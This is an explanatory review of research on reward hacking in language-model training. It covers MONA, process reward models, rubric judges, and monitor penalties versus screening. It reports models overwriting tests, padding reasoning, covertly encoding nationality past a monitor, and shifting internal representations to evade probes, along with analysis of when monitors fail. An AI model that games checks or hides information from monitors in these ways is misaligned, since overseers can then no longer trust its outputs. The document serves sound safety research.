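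Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its second reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. The agent can write varied tests or ten copies of one easy test.

| First step | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total in ordinary training | Score for the first step in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
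| Ten copies of an easy test | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the copies, because they make the second step easier. MONA favours the varied tests, because the later reward of 1.0 doesn't count towards the first step. If the overseer gave both sets of tests 0.8, MONA would favour neither, but ordinary training would still favour the copies. The overseer therefore doesn't have to spot the trick, as long as it doesn't rate the copies higher.

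### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues tested almost exactly this case with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. A second model graded the tests it wrote for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on independent tests. This held across ten runs of each method.

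In the second experiment, an agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and income minus expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher than this, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, which showed that its summaries still contained the information in a less visible form. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

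The monitor's penalty probably did not cause the ordinary agent to hide the information. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still left them out and passed the information on covertly.

The third experiment used a small gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can earn more by blocking a camera with a box and then pushing two boxes in. In the released data from neural-network training, the ordinary agent hacked 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time. The MONA agent never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Training with MONA also removed the hack from an agent that started out using it every time, so MONA does more than steer exploration away from hacks.

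These conditions favour MONA, because the researchers designed the environments around multi-step hacks and, in the gridworld, calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task correctly. They also tried a game in which two agents bid against each other, but the result was inconclusive because the agents never settled into the expected collusion under ordinary training.

### Approval that depends on results

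MONA protects less well when approval depends on the outcome of a step. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality, so the hack returned even though training still optimized only one step at a time. A developer who automatically grades each step by whether the task later succeeds could reintroduce the problem in the same way.

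The safest overseer approves only actions that would help it finish the task itself, but this rules out any plan it couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful an action is to an agent that will continue the task. They warn against relying too readily on a more capable predictor. A prediction market, for example, might correctly forecast a high reward because of the nationality hidden in a loan summary, without revealing the reason.

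Developers can also shorten the planning horizon, so that training counts only the rewards from the next few steps. In the gridworld, a longer horizon tended to make the agent better at the task but more likely to hack. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, the agent could plan further ahead without hacking. A developer who doesn't know how many steps a hack takes would have to guess at a safe horizon.

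### Single-step hacks and lost performance

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the agent could still special-case the tests, though the experiment's penalty for long code may have discouraged this. MONA also makes no difference when a model gives one response and receives one score, because ordinary training then has no later rewards to remove.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this trade because they think single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent. This pragmatic argument depends on each step being small enough for the overseer to judge. If a step consists of an entire software project, a hack within it may be no easier to spot than one spread over many steps. MONA also removes only the training incentive for multi-step hacks. A model could still make a set-up move that happens to earn approval, or carry out a hack for reasons it learned elsewhere.

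The other drawback is weaker performance. MONA would in theory find the best policy if the overseer's approval were perfect, but with a real overseer it can't deliberately learn a good strategy whose early steps look pointless. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. In 2025 they advised developers to try better monitoring first, and to keep MONA for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable.

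Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval in the gridworld with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the chance that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another the chance that it was part of the hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath ran most settings only once and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have learned too little to do either the task or the hack. Until someone runs a longer test, MONA's best results depend on an overseer that already knows which actions are good.

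## Rewarding the steps of the reasoning

MONA rewards each action with an overseer's approval. Developers can similarly reward each step of a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. This is called process supervision, and the scores usually come from a process reward model, which estimates how likely each step is to be right. Outcome supervision rewards only the final result, such as a correct answer.

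### The case for scoring steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. A model rewarded for correct answers and a model trained to imitate people's worked solutions got similar shares of answers wrong (23.5 and 22.3 percent). But when the answer was right, the first model's reasoning contained an error 19.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.4 percent for the second. In one case, the first model reached the right number of face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

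They also expected process supervision to remove some incentives to tamper with the reward. An assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction could earn more reward by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Rating each action separately could remove that incentive, for the same reason as in MONA.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels of individual reasoning steps. When it chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem from MATH, a set of hard math problems, it picked a correct one 78.2 percent of the time, more often than a reward model trained on final answers did. They argued that process supervision is inherently safer because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed. However, they used the reward model's scores only to choose among finished solutions.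 They did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions, so that model could not learn to exploit them.

### Turning step scores into a reward

Suppose a solution has three right steps, one wrong step and a wrong final answer. The process reward model gives 1 to each right step and 0 to the wrong one. The solver then learns to add 16 trivial steps, such as restating the question, without changing the answer.

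| Way of combining the scores | Original solution | Padded solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 19 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |

Padding a solution with trivial steps raises the sum and the average of the step scores but not the minimum. Multiplying the scores together, as Lightman and colleagues did, favours shorter solutions. If the process reward model gives each trivial step a 99 percent chance of being right, adding 16 of them reduces the product by about 15 percent.

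Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested a reward that includes the average:

0.4 × average step score + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 if the process reward model accepts the whole solution and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, padding raises the total from 0.30 to 0.38.

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a gain of 0.08 from padding can have as much effect as the 0.6 for a favourable verdict. If three responses score 0.30 and the padded one scores 0.38, the padded response gets the same advantage as if it had solved the problem and scored 1.0. Whenever all the responses in a group get the same verdict, the step scores alone determine the update.

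The rule for combining step scores into one score for the whole solution hardly matters when choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2 percent of problems right using the product of the step scores and 77.6 percent using the minimum. The rule matters much more in training, because the model can learn to write solutions that score well under it.

### Extra problems, extra steps and single steps

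Rahman and colleagues used process reward models that write a label for each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. The more successful version also explains each label before giving it. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with these models on 17,000 maths problems, without using the correct answers, and found three exploits.

When the reward was the verdict alone and there were no rules about format, the solver learned to follow a wrong answer with an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case, it answered 2.5 when the right answer was 204 minutes, then multiplied a matrix by a number and received full marks. With both versions of the process reward model, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps while test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

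The team responded by giving zero reward unless a response had exactly one answer section and one boxed answer, with nothing after them. With this rule, training on the verdict no longer collapsed. The solver averaged 47.4 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 34.5 percent before reinforcement learning and 43.9 percent after training on the correct answers.

The number of steps grew when the team added the average step score to the reward, even with the format rules in place. The solver used 19 steps on one problem early in training and 39 on the same problem later, splitting simple conversions into several sentences. Both solutions reached the right answer, but the longer one wrongly listed 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, then discarded it. If the process reward model detected that error, it would lower the total reward by about 0.01 in a 39-step solution and 0.02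 in a 19-step one. This reward led to the lowest accuracy of the four the team compared.

Without a step penalty, the number of steps also grew under a rule called Selective Advantage. This rule reinforces only the right steps in solutions that score above the group's average and discourages only the wrong steps in those that score below it. As solutions grew longer, the process reward model judged them poorly and marked few steps as wrong, so the rule made little difference. Selective Advantage still gave the best accuracy of the four, 44.0 percent on three benchmarks compared with 41.1 percent for the verdict alone.

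The opposite happened under a rule that gives each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution. Without a step penalty, the solver learned to put its entire solution into one step, because the rule compares each step with the average step in the whole group. Suppose 15 solutions have ten right steps, each worth 0.1, and one solution has a single right step worth 1. The average step is worth about 0.106. The single step therefore gets a step advantage of about +12, while the first step of each longer solution gets about −0.8, even though all 16 solutions are entirely correct.

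Both rules divide by the number of steps, yet one led to longer solutions and the other to shorter ones. A developer can easily catch either problem by plotting the average number of steps during training. A steady rise or a sudden fall without better test accuracy is a reason to inspect the solutions.

### Judging a solution by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame much of this kind of hacking on the usual practice of crediting each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. In one of their examples, a solution with a wrong answer began with three planning steps, which scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The next six steps, which tried to solve the problem, included several errors, and their scores added up to −0.17. Training on this solution made the planning more likely and most of the solving less likely. Stopping after the plan would have raised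 the total score from 2.54 to 2.71. Models trained this way learned to describe a method without carrying it out.

Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst score, and later steps get nothing. To approximate this, PURE multiplies each step's score r by a weight proportional to

exp(−r / T)

where the weights add up to 1 and T is a small number, 0.1 in the main experiments. The lowest score then dominates. In the example the worst score was −0.70, so an exact minimum would discourage the first seven steps equally, including the planning.

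Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25 when trained with summed scores, while training with the minimum score stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Using the minimum also took about 30 percent as many steps as training on correct answers to reach the same accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Reward used with Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% |
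| Correct answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores only, using the minimum | 49.3% |
| Step scores, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

These figures come from the best saved version of each model. Later, at about training step 270, the true accuracy of the model trained on step scores alone fell sharply while its step reward rose. Every run that relied only on step scores eventually hacked the reward. The models learned to write "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without information on whether more steps follow, so it gave these responses high scores.

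The planning example shows why the minimum could not prevent this. A response containing only the three planning steps would have a minimum of 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the full attempt. Using the minimum removes the reward for padding, but it still rewards leaving out any step that might be wrong.

Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable, because an empty response could no longer score well on those problems. It is less certain that the combination improves accuracy, since most of its 4-point lead over step scores alone comes from one benchmark. On the other four, the combination averages about 46 percent and step scores alone about 45 percent. The combination also did best with two other starting models, by 2 to 3 points.

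Cheng and colleagues saw two other failures. When they compared each response's score with the average score per step in the rest of its group, the model learned to avoid the blank lines that separate steps, so its whole solution counted as one step. Comparing token by token avoided this bias. In another run, they doubled the weight of the step scores, and training collapsed within five updates once long, repetitive responses with correct answers appeared. They gave zero reward to responses that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

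### Training against a process reward model

Two widely used process reward models also failed in *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), which used their scores as the only reward when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition. Skywork's reward model estimates the chance of eventual success. Training on it raised the reward from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. Qwen's reward model looks for errors and takes the lowest score given to any step. Training on it raised the reward to 1.0 within 100 steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The trained model answered every problem with one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no mathematical error.

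To see what the Skywork model was rewarding, the team rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the original model's solutions. Style accounted for about 43 percent of the gain. The other 57 percent remained after rephrasing, but accuracy stayed so low that this part can't have come mostly from correct reasoning either.

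This was a harsh test because a model this small can solve very few AIME problems, so it could earn little reward from honest work compared with hacking. Cheng and colleagues started with a stronger model and easier problems, and got hundreds of useful training steps before the scores for reasoning steps failed.

The Qwen model's scores barely depended on the question. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the question, the average score fell by only 0.07. A checker with that weakness could easily reward a correct solution to the wrong problem, as happened in *ScalePRM*. The model resisted a direct search for text that would raise its scores on flawed solutions, yet reinforcement learning exploited it almost immediately. The search only added text to existing solutions, whereas training could replace them with a sentence that contained nothing to mark wrong.

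Process reward models have become much better at finding mistakes. ProcessBench tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution. The model from Cheng and colleagues scored 57.5 out of 100, and the best model in *ScalePRM* scored 67.5. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 85.2 for a model with only 4 billion parameters. But *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that such tests don't show how a scorer behaves when solutions are optimised against it. Finding errors in other models' genuine attempts at a problem is also a different task from recognising a response that doesn't try to solve it.

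### Scoring answers with a rubric

Tasks such as giving medical advice have no single correct answer, so developers often score responses with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. An LLM judge checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics usually score the answer rather than the reasoning, but they have a similar weakness, because a response can earn points for many small things without being good overall.

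In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models then checked the criteria that each judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training on medical questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting a response that met only half of a two-part requirement or crediting a claim that the response only implied.

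Using a stronger judge in training did not fix the problems with the rubric. On medical questions, the three checkers preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8 percent of prompts when they followed the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they compared overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight went to including something and only 8.6 percent to being correct or leaving things out. Their explanation fits the results but is unproven, because they did not train with a rebalanced rubric.

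They also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write them without the rubric. In every run, this difference reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the peak in the three checkers' scores. When the training judge was weak, its own score kept rising and so gave no such warning.

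Several newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, and tracks the reward on the full rubric to check that the method isn't just slowing learning. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training begins. To help test such methods, Wang, Hao and colleagues built a training environment with known biases planted in the judge, so that researchers can identify when a model starts to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

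### When to use step scores

Step scores are most useful for catching errors in a real attempt, especially when a wrong step happens to lead to a right answer. They are much less reliable for detecting whether a response is an attempt at all, so training also needs something that requires a complete answer to the right question. Correct answers for some of the problems are the best option where they exist. Without them, strict format rules and a verdict on the whole solution worked in *ScalePRM*, but only on maths and for the length of those runs.

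It also seems safer to use step labels to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce, as Selective Advantage does, than to reward each correct step. If a developer does reward each correct step, trivial ones should get no reward. Lightman and colleagues had a separate label for steps that were correct but made no progress, and counted them as good because this gave slightly better rankings. Withholding credit from these steps changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer could do this with little effect on ranking. None of these experiments tested whether withholding credit would prevent padding in reinforcement learning.

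Scoring steps doesn't by itself protect against tampering as Uesato and colleagues hoped. Their argument, like MONA, requires that later scores not count towards earlier steps. They do count when the step scores are combined by taking either their sum or their minimum, so training can still favour an early step that makes it easier for later ones to score well.

Most of this evidence comes from maths, where Uesato and colleagues note that bad reasoning usually leads to bad answers. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates a user into giving a high rating. Scoring the steps could help more in those tasks, but only if the model writes the manipulation down and the scorer can recognise it. Training pressure may discourage the model from writing it down.

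## Penalising answers that a monitor flags

While process reward models give credit for good steps, monitors look for bad responses so that developers can penalise them or screen them out. Some of the best evidence on how well this works comes from an open coding environment with a loophole that a small model finds without encouragement.

### A model that can replace its own tests

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems. Code earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The prompt names the function that runs the tests. If the model's code defines a function with the same name, the model's function replaces the real tests, so a wrong solution can earn the full 3.5 points. The model answers without written reasoning, so a monitor can examine only the code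 or the model's internal activations.

A response counts as a hack if it passes the model's own version of the tests but fails the real ones. In this environment, mentioned earlier, hacking rose from 0.09 percent of responses (counting failed attempts) to about 79 percent. The model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end, in another 14 percent of responses, it replaced the tests even though it solved the problem. The researchers used different function names in this final evaluation, so the model had not simply memorised one name.

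### Penalising hacks or discarding them

The team published a first benchmark in December 2025, with three runs of 200 steps for each method. It compared penalties with screening, which discards flagged responses, and with inoculation prompting, which encourages the hack in the training prompt. The penalty was 3 points, enough to cancel the reward for passing.

With a perfect monitor, which used the true labels, the penalty kept the hacking rate at about zero, while screening left it at 0.9 percent. Penalties also worked better with imperfect monitors. A probe used as a penalty prevented hacking in all three runs, but the same probe used for screening failed to prevent it in one. An LLM judge limited hacking when used as a penalty but failed in two of three runs when used for screening. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20 percent in four screening runs and one penalty run.

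Hacking could survive even when a perfect monitor removed every hack it flagged from training, because the monitor's labels covered only successful hacks. A response that replaced the tests and also solved the problem counted as correct, so it stayed in the update and earned full reward, which reinforced the habit of replacing the tests. With a penalty, flagged hacks stay in the update with a low score, which discourages the habit.

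This mattered more in longer training. When Wong and colleagues repeated the perfect-monitor screening with ten seeds (different random orderings of the training data) and 400 steps, hacking took over in four of the ten runs. A developer who uses screening should therefore flag every attempt to tamper with the tests, whether or not the solution is right.

When the monitor wrongly flags an honest response, screening does less damage than a penalty because it discards the response without punishing it. In the 2025 benchmark, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties at the same monitor accuracy. Discarding too many responses is still dangerous. In one run, the monitor screened out more than half of the responses, and the few hacks it missed made up most of what remained.

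### When hacking stops paying

Whether a penalty removes the incentive to hack depends on the monitor's errors and on how often honest work succeeds. Around the time that hacking usually took off, the model was solving about 35 percent of the problems. Suppose a monitor is right about 90 percent of hacks and 90 percent of honest responses, and makes its mistakes at random. A flagged hack earns 0.5 points and an unflagged one earns 3.5, so the average hack is worth

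0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 points 35 percent of the time, but a false alarm costs it 3 points 10 percent of the time. Its average value is

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work therefore pays better, but a less accurate monitor reverses the order.

| Monitor's accuracy | Average hack | Average honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
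| 82.5% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |

More generally, honest work pays better only if

penalty × (share of hacks flagged − share of honest responses flagged) > 3 × (1 − solve rate)

With a penalty of 3 points, the two flagging rates must differ by more than the share of problems that the model fails, here 65 percentage points. This difference is more useful to a developer than accuracy, which depends on how common hacks are in the sample.

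The condition is much harder to meet on difficult problems. If the model never solves a problem, even a perfect monitor with a 3-point penalty only lowers the reward for a hack to 0.5 points, the same as for an honest failure. One of the 2025 runs failed in roughly this way. The team had simulated a 90-percent-accurate monitor by flipping a tenth of the true labels, and hacks still earned 0.8 points on average, more than the 0.5 that most failed attempts earned. The team calculated that a 4-point penalty would have lowered the average for hacks to −0.1, though honest answers flagged by mistake would also have lost more points.

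### Errors that training can exploit

The calculation assumes that every hack has the same chance of escaping. Suppose that nine-tenths of hacks take a form that the monitor always flags, and a tenth take a form it always misses. The monitor still catches 90 percent of hacks, and the average hack is still worth 0.8 points. But the flagged form earns 0.5 points and the missed form earns 3.5, so training favours the missed form. Once every hack takes that form, the monitor catches none. Random errors don't have this effect, because a form that escapes once is no more likely than any other to escape again.

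*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) defines a "detection frontier", which describes this weakness better than an average does. For each level of reward, the frontier is the lowest probability of detection among all strategies that earn at least that much. In the example, the average detection rate for a reward of 3.5 points starts at 90 percent, but the frontier is zero from the beginning. Developers rarely know the frontier, because the strategies that define it may be too rare to appear in the data they use to test the monitor.

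Wong and colleagues tested two realistic monitors as penalties, with ten runs of 400 steps each. One was a probe trained on examples of deception and related behaviour from outside the coding environment. The other was an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, whose prompt described reward hacking in general without mentioning this loophole. Most runs with either monitor still produced reward hacking. The models trained with the judge solved only slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

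The monitors' error rates before training explain part of this failure. On a test set of responses from the coding environment, the probe flagged 51 percent of hacks and about 10 percent of other responses, a difference of 41 points. The judge flagged 67 percent and 3.5 percent, a difference of 64 points. Both differences are below the calculated requirement of 65 points. Hacking would therefore have earned much more reward than not hacking under the probe, even without any change in how the model hacked, and about the same reward under the judge.

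Learned evasion explains the rest. Simulated monitors with random errors suppressed hacking and improved performance as well as or better than the realistic ones, even when they were no more accurate. A simulated monitor with 70 percent accuracy has a difference of only 40 points, almost the same as the probe's. The comparison isn't perfect, because the errors also split differently between missed hacks and false alarms, but it suggests that developers should care as much about whether errors follow a pattern as about how many there are.

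### Changes in presentation and in representations

A model can evade a probe by changing what it writes or by changing how it represents the same text internally. Wong and colleagues separated the two effects by running the trained model's responses through the original model. If the probe misses a hack even on the original model's activations, the cause is the text. Any further drop in the probe's score on the trained model's activations must come from changed representations, which the team calls representation drift.

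In every run with the probe penalty, the model first learned to present hacks in ways the probe missed. Its representations shifted only after hacking had become common. Someone who inspected the model only at the end of training would find both changes but could miss which came first. This drift in the representations lowered the probe's score, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.24. Most of the drift was in the layer that the probe read and a nearby one. The training algorithm had access only to the resulting reward, not to the probe's internal workings.

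The models evaded the judge by changing how they presented their answers. These changes also fooled judges that were not used in training. In the first three runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, while the accuracy of three other judges, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, fell by 34, 33 and 30 points. The estimates are imprecise (the 95 percent interval for GLM 5.1 runs from 12 to 48 points), but they show that a second judge made by a different company is not necessarily an independent check. Judges may share weaknesses, and all of these used the same prompt.

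More capable judges stayed more effective when the team trained models against them. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were about equally accurate before training, at 85 and 86 percent. After training, models penalised by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent of problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those penalised by Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

### Why the first probe worked

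The probe penalty of December 2025 prevented hacking in all three runs, while the one in the later study often failed. The main difference was probably the data used to train the probes. The 2025 probe learned from hacks of this environment, written by models that had learned to exploit it, and it separated hacks from other responses almost perfectly on held-out examples. The later probe learned from other kinds of deception and missed about half the hacks before training began.

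The 2025 probe may have been good enough to stop hacking even though it was only 80 percent accurate during training. Those runs contained at most three hacks each, so nearly all of its errors must have been false alarms. If it flagged almost every hack and 20 percent of honest responses, the gap between the two rates was close to 80 points, well above the 65 needed.

Wong and colleagues also tested a new probe trained on hacks from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, hacking never took over and the representations did not drift. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new seeds, but its score fell by 0.32 because of drift. These results support the explanation that the difference came from the training data. The probe's practical value is limited, since a developer would need to let the model hack first and could fully prevent drift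 only by repeating the same runs.

The longer training seems less important. The 2025 runs lasted 200 steps and the later ones 400, but with the later probe, the model had learned both kinds of evasion within the first 200. The number of seeds matters more in judging how far to trust the original result, because even a method that fails in 40 percent of runs would succeed in all three about 22 percent of the time. The two probes also had different designs and read different layers, so these comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the data.

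### How strong a penalty should be

A weak penalty can leave hacking with the higher expected reward, and a strong one can make avoiding the monitor more important than solving the problem. Wong and colleagues varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for passing, and varied how readily the monitor flagged a response. When the penalty was small or the monitor flagged too little, the model hacked despite occasional penalties. Stronger signals from the monitor reduced hacking but increased drift in the probes.

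The strongest setting penalised every response in proportion to the probe's score, by up to twice the reward for passing. In 40 percent of these runs, the model stopped seriously attempting the problems. An empty or irrelevant answer avoided the penalty, so it scored better than an honest attempt that failed and raised a false alarm. The team counts these runs as hacking the monitor, which is sensible because they would look like successes if the team counted only overwritten tests.

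GRPO limits what a larger penalty can achieve because it rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose a group of 16 responses contains one correct solution, one hack and 14 honest failures, and the monitor flags only the hack.

| Penalty | Advantage of the flagged hack | Advantage of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.26 | +3.87 |
| 6 | −2.83 | +2.83 |
| 12 | −3.68 | +1.44 |
| 24 | −3.83 | +0.80 |

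Doubling the penalty to 6 points makes a large difference because a flagged hack then scores below an honest failure. Further increases barely lower the hack's advantage but greatly reduce the credit for the correct solution.

*TAP* (2026) found a similar problem when training agents that could check whether an action was safe before taking it. The researchers multiplied the negative rewards by 4 and by 8, but most episodes that carried a risk still ended in a violation, and the agents rarely learned to check.

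This weakens a standard argument from the economics of law enforcement, that inspections can be rare if the punishment is severe enough. Gans and Holden (2026) point out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that AI developers write the training objective, so they can set punishments much larger than the gain from cheating. They show that rare audits can then deter cheating, provided that the evidence survives any attempt to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will happen. But suppose a GRPO group contains one hack and 15 honest failures. An undetected hack gets an advantage of +3.87, and a detected one gets −3.87 under any penalty above 3 points. Training therefore reinforces the hack on average if audits catch fewer than half of such cases. A developer who wants to rely on rare audits would have to change how GRPO rescales rewards.

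Strong penalties can also make a probe worse at detecting hacks without anyone noticing during training. In one run, the penalty kept the model from ever learning to hack, so every flag was a false alarm. The probe flagged about 60 percent of responses at the start, but the model's representations gradually drifted until the flags almost disappeared. When Wong and colleagues then showed this model hacks written by other models, the probe detected only 48 percent of them, down from 89 percent before training.

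Screening completely avoided representation drift when the monitor was a probe, probably because the model can't learn from a discarded response which representations lower the score. The model could still learn hacks presented in ways the probe missed. When the monitor was a judge, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

### Easier problems

The team also tried easier problems. On the standard set, where the untrained model solved 20 percent, all ten unmonitored runs hacked. On an easier set of the same size, where it solved 49 percent, six of ten hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. The easier set helped both monitored and unmonitored runs. Training for twice as long made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the hack.

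This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that GRPO gives an undetected exploit a smaller advantage on easier problems. Rewarding each test passed delayed hacking only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant, although such partial credit might be expected to help in the same way.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why difficult problems can also favour concealed hacking over open hacking. In the model, an agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way the monitor detects less often, or report that the task can't be solved. Suppose success is worth 1 point and honest work subtracts 0.2. Cheating subtracts 0.05, and concealing it subtracts another 0.05. The monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of concealed cheating, and anything it catches earns no reward.

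| Action | Solvable task | Unsolvable task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.80 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With the penalty, open cheating earns almost no reward. The agent earns the most by working honestly if it knows it can solve the task, and by concealing its cheating if it knows it can't. If it is unsure, concealed cheating has a higher expected reward than honest work once the chance that the task is unsolvable exceeds 25 percent.

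A penalty on top of the lost reward makes concealment even more attractive compared with open cheating, because the agent has more to lose from being caught. The penalty can still make honesty the best option, but only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work. If the monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of honest responses in this example, the penalty has to be more than 2.4 times the reward. A developer can't calculate this threshold from the monitor's flags alone, because the calculation requires knowing how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

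Hochberg also shows that a penalty can appear to work before it fails. If concealed cheating starts rare, it takes longer to overtake open cheating, and meanwhile the number of flags may fall. This fits the general pattern in the coding environment, but those experiments did not test the model directly. They did not measure whether Qwen3-4B could tell which problems it would fail, and GRPO alone could explain why easier problems helped.

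### Improved designs in other environments

Wong and colleagues used these findings to design better monitors for two more environments. In the first, the model answers patients' medical questions, each followed by a leading question that suggests a diagnosis. Half of the suggestions are wrong. Agreeing with a doctor's reference answer earns 1 point. The hack is to agree with the patient's wrong suggestion, which earns only half a point.

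In the second environment, the model writes one-paragraph biographies and earns points for detail, factual correctness and quality. Detail counts double, which leads the model to invent facts.

The improved designs flagged more responses, used easier problems and more capable judges, and replaced penalties with screening for the probes. The table gives the change in the hacking rate, in percentage points, compared with unmonitored training.

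| Environment | Monitor | Ordinary penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical advice | LLM judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies | LLM judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In the medical environment, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of models trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. The probe's accuracy hardly explains its success, since it was 62 percent at the stricter threshold and 61 percent at the lower threshold used in the improved design. The probe flagged 18 percent of hacks and 10 percent of other responses at the stricter threshold, and 75 percent of hacks and 48 percent of other responses at the lower one. So many false alarms would have been very damaging with a large penalty, but screening only discarded the flagged responses.

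The biography probe was much less successful. It detected 68 percent of the hacks in its test data but only about 30 percent of those that appeared as hacking became established during training. Screening and easier problems made its results slightly worse, so this combination does not help on every task.

The improved judge stopped the model from filling biographies with invented facts, but the model was still less accurate than one trained without the loophole. About 32 percent of its claims were correct, compared with 23 percent before training, 11 percent with no monitor and 49 percent when detail did not count double. Fixing the weights in the reward therefore worked better than adding a monitor to a flawed reward. Wong and colleagues conclude that no monitor they tested fully prevented hacking without reducing performance.

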